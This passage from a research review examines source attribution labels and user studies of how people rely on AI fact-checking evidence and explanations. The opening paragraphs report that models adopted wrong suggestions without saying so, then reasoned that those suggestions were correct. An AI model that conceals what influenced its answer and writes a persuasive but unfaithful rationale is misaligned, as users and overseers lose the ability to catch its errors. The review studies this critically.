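Training labels of this kind compare answers with and without a source, so they show whether the source changed the answer but not how. A passage can supply the answer, lead the model to use something it learned in training, or make it favor one of two guesses, and CREDIT gives all three the same label. A passage that only confirms what the model would have answered counts as non-influential, even if the model attended to it heavily.

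The labels don't cover the reasoning between source and answer either. When models adopted a wrong suggestion without saying so, their reasoning usually argued that the suggestion was correct. For example, one model argued that a cough suppressant treats allergies because allergies can cause a dry cough. Correcting the final line would disclose the suggestion's influence but leave that argument in place.

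Tracing what attention carries from one position to another requires interventions inside the network, such as activation patching, and their results also need careful interpretation. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared three components that made a value about equally readable inside a model (within 12% of one another), but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

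## Studies of people who use evidence and explanations

Most users read a rationale to decide whether to accept the answer. Controlled studies can test how well this works by giving groups of people different kinds of support, making sure some answers are wrong, and counting how many wrong answers each group accepts.

Studies of explanations often merge three outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the model's output from it, and whether they catch the model's errors. One can occur without another. In the study by Feldhus and colleagues, people preferred GPT-3.5's news descriptions to heatmaps but predicted the classifier's output no better with them. The ratings of CLUE measured only liking, and ELIA's quiz measured whether students understood the display. The document-image study tested error detection, but without a comparison group. The studies below measure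 liking and error detection, but none asked people to predict the model's output.

### When everyone can open the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recruited 208 non-experts through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person judged the same eight claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI system based on Qwen2.5-14B gave a verdict and a certainty score for each claim, and four of the eight verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

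Seventy people received CLUE explanations of what made the system more or less certain. Another 69 received explanations that supported the verdict with quotations from the evidence. The remaining 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on, on the same screen.

| | CLUE explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
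|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Usefulness of explanation (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The three groups made the right decision, using a correct verdict or declining a wrong one, 70%, 68% and 69% of the time. The explanations had no significant effect on reliance or confidence, but people rated the verdict explanations significantly more useful than the bare restatement.

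Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance (accepting wrong answers) when people have access to the evidence. The result is consistent with this but can't establish it, because every group had the evidence. A harmful effect also remains possible, since the verdict group used 4 percentage points more wrong verdicts than the group without explanations, and the paper's test statistic implies a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Declining a verdict doesn't show that someone caught an error, because a person who merely felt unsure would also choose more research.

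Participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the evidence, more than on any other source, and only three people never opened a document. The published version, also a chapter of Sun's thesis, adds that people used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions they based on evidence and in 64% of their other decisions. This comparison doesn't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, and people may have turned to the evidence because a verdict already looked doubtful.

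The paper's results on trust contradict each other. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more (r = 0.43), but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for combining the groups to reverse the sign, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### Passages compared with explanations

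*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence with explanations by giving them to different people. It split 162 people into three groups of 54. Each person checked 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The first group had the whole article, the second had three paragraphs found by keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model.

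| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Usefulness of support (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

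The calculated rows follow from the two above them. If 30% of the answers are wrong and people accept a share f of those, then

acceptance − accuracy = 0.6f − 0.3

For the explanation group, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so f is about 0.60 and people caught about 40% of the errors. This is hard to see in overall accuracy, because accepting every answer would score 70%. The groups differed widely in error detection, but not significantly in overall accuracy. The explanation group caught the fewest errors and also gave its support the highest usefulness rating. It trusted the answering system more (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3 for the other groups), although it trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs.

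The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage, however. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model actually asked to check would probably have defended fewer wrong answers. The keyword search may also have given the paragraph group a clue. The query included the answer, so if the answer was "Alberta, Canada" for a study that took place in Scotland, the paragraphs would not mention Alberta.

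Two earlier studies also tested passages and explanations together. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check 20 difficult claims each, with 16 people per group. The passages were ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and the explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was right on 78% of the claims. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and each answer came with or without an explanation and with or without links to three web pages. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

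| Study and AI answer | Neither | Passages or links | Explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si, AI wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% |
| Si, AI correct | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% |
| Kim, AI wrong | 21.8% | 31.8% | 17.2% | 23.1% |
| Kim, AI correct | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Scores in the study by Kim and colleagues are low partly because it used questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Still, in both studies, when the AI was wrong, people did worst with an explanation alone and best with passages or links alone. Giving people both recovered only part of the loss, although with 16 people per group the difference between 35% and 43% was not significant.

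Part of the drop from 49% to 35% may have come from the AI's verdict misleading people, rather than from the explanation. In the study by Si and colleagues, only people who got an explanation saw the verdict. In the study by Kim and colleagues, everyone saw the AI's answer, and the explanation lowered accuracy by only 4.6 points when that answer was wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, varied which parts of an AI fact-checker's output people saw. Ten groups of about 72 people each rated the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. Nine groups each saw a different display from the fact-checker, and the tenth had no assistance. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Where it was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly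 worse than unassisted raters. People who saw the verdict with just a confidence score also did worse. The verdict alone had no significant effect, and neither did reasoning without a verdict. So a wrong verdict seems to mislead people most when something backs it up, even if that is only a confidence score.

### Why a fluent rationale can hide errors

A rationale helps readers catch errors only if rationales for wrong answers look different from rationales for correct ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the averages were 2.58 and 2.81. Explanations therefore roughly doubled the ratings for both correct and wrong answers.

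Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and its rationales are convincing for 95% of its correct answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. A convincing rationale then raises the probability that the answer is correct to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.12), or 85%. An unconvincing one means the answer is probably wrong. If a more fluent model also writes convincing rationales for 95% of its wrong answers, a convincing rationale leaves the probability at 70%. A reader who still treats a convincing rationale as evidence that the answer is correct will accept more errors than before.

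Readers do use such signs when explanations contain them. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones. The difference may partly reflect the three questions involved, since the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. But in the study by Si and colleagues, people who had only an explanation and recognized that it was wrong also cited a contradiction within it more often than any other reason (41%). A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often. None of these studies varied fluency by itself, so its effect on error detection is an inference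 from results like these.

People also read less of the source text when they are given rationales. In the study by Si and colleagues, people took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Many said they found an explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the groups given explanations were much less likely to open all the documents.

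### Displays that help people catch errors

Showing people the source passages has the best record of improving their accuracy. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a display of search results with selected quotations was the only one of nine that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The evidence is moderate, since one significant result among nine (p = 0.023) could be luck. The unassisted group could also search the web, so the display saved people the work of finding evidence but didn't give them evidence the others couldn't get.

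In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and a display that included the fact-checker's verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate overall. Most studies of explanations test people once, on a task they have just learned, so they would miss such a change.

Passages have to be easy to reach. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though more careful participants may simply have clicked more. In the study by Warren and colleagues, almost everyone opened documents that were already on the screen. The two tasks also differed in other ways, but putting the passages next to the answer is a simple precaution.

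There is less evidence that linking a rationale to particular spans helps. Si and colleagues showed people passages alongside explanations that cited the passages, in an interface that highlighted keywords, but people caught fewer errors than with passages alone. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the explanations quoted the documents, and some participants said that mismatches with the evidence had alerted them to mistakes. However, no group saw the same explanations without the quotations, so the effect of the quotations is unknown.

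Another approach is to show people the conflict. Si and colleagues gave a fifth group one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, showing both arguments is better overall only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. Passages alone did about as well where the explanation had been wrong and somewhat better where it had been right. Opposing arguments also prevented overreliance in the study by Jain and colleagues, but they gave no benefit when the fact-checker was right. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people accepted wrong verdicts least often with CLUE's explanations, which point out conflicts within a single text, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

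### Judging support without seeing dependence

Participants in these studies can judge whether a passage supports a rationale, but they can't rerun the model without the passage to find out whether the answer depended on it. A participant who accepts a correct answer therefore gets the same score whether or not the rationale is faithful.

Some of the rationales could not have been faithful. Kim and colleagues told a model which answer to defend, and Irons and colleagues had a model invent wrong answers and later justify them. These rationales gave reasons to believe an answer but could not describe how a system had reached it. Kim and colleagues make this distinction themselves, and it doesn't weaken their findings about reliance. But high ratings for such explanations are not evidence of faithfulness.

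Warren and colleagues came closer to claiming that the verdict depended on particular parts of the evidence. They made sure that every verdict explanation opened with a statement that it listed the parts of the evidence with the most impact on the verdict. The explanations came from a prompt, and the researchers did not check this statement by removing those parts. Participants could not check it either.

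A study could test whether people understand what a model's answer depends on by asking them to predict what the model would answer if a certain passage were missing or altered, then scoring their predictions against actual runs. This would measure the second outcome, predicting the model. People could often guess the result from the question, the passages and the answer, so the study would need a control group that sees only those. It would show that the rationale told people something about what the answer depended on only if people who also saw the rationale predicted better than the control group.
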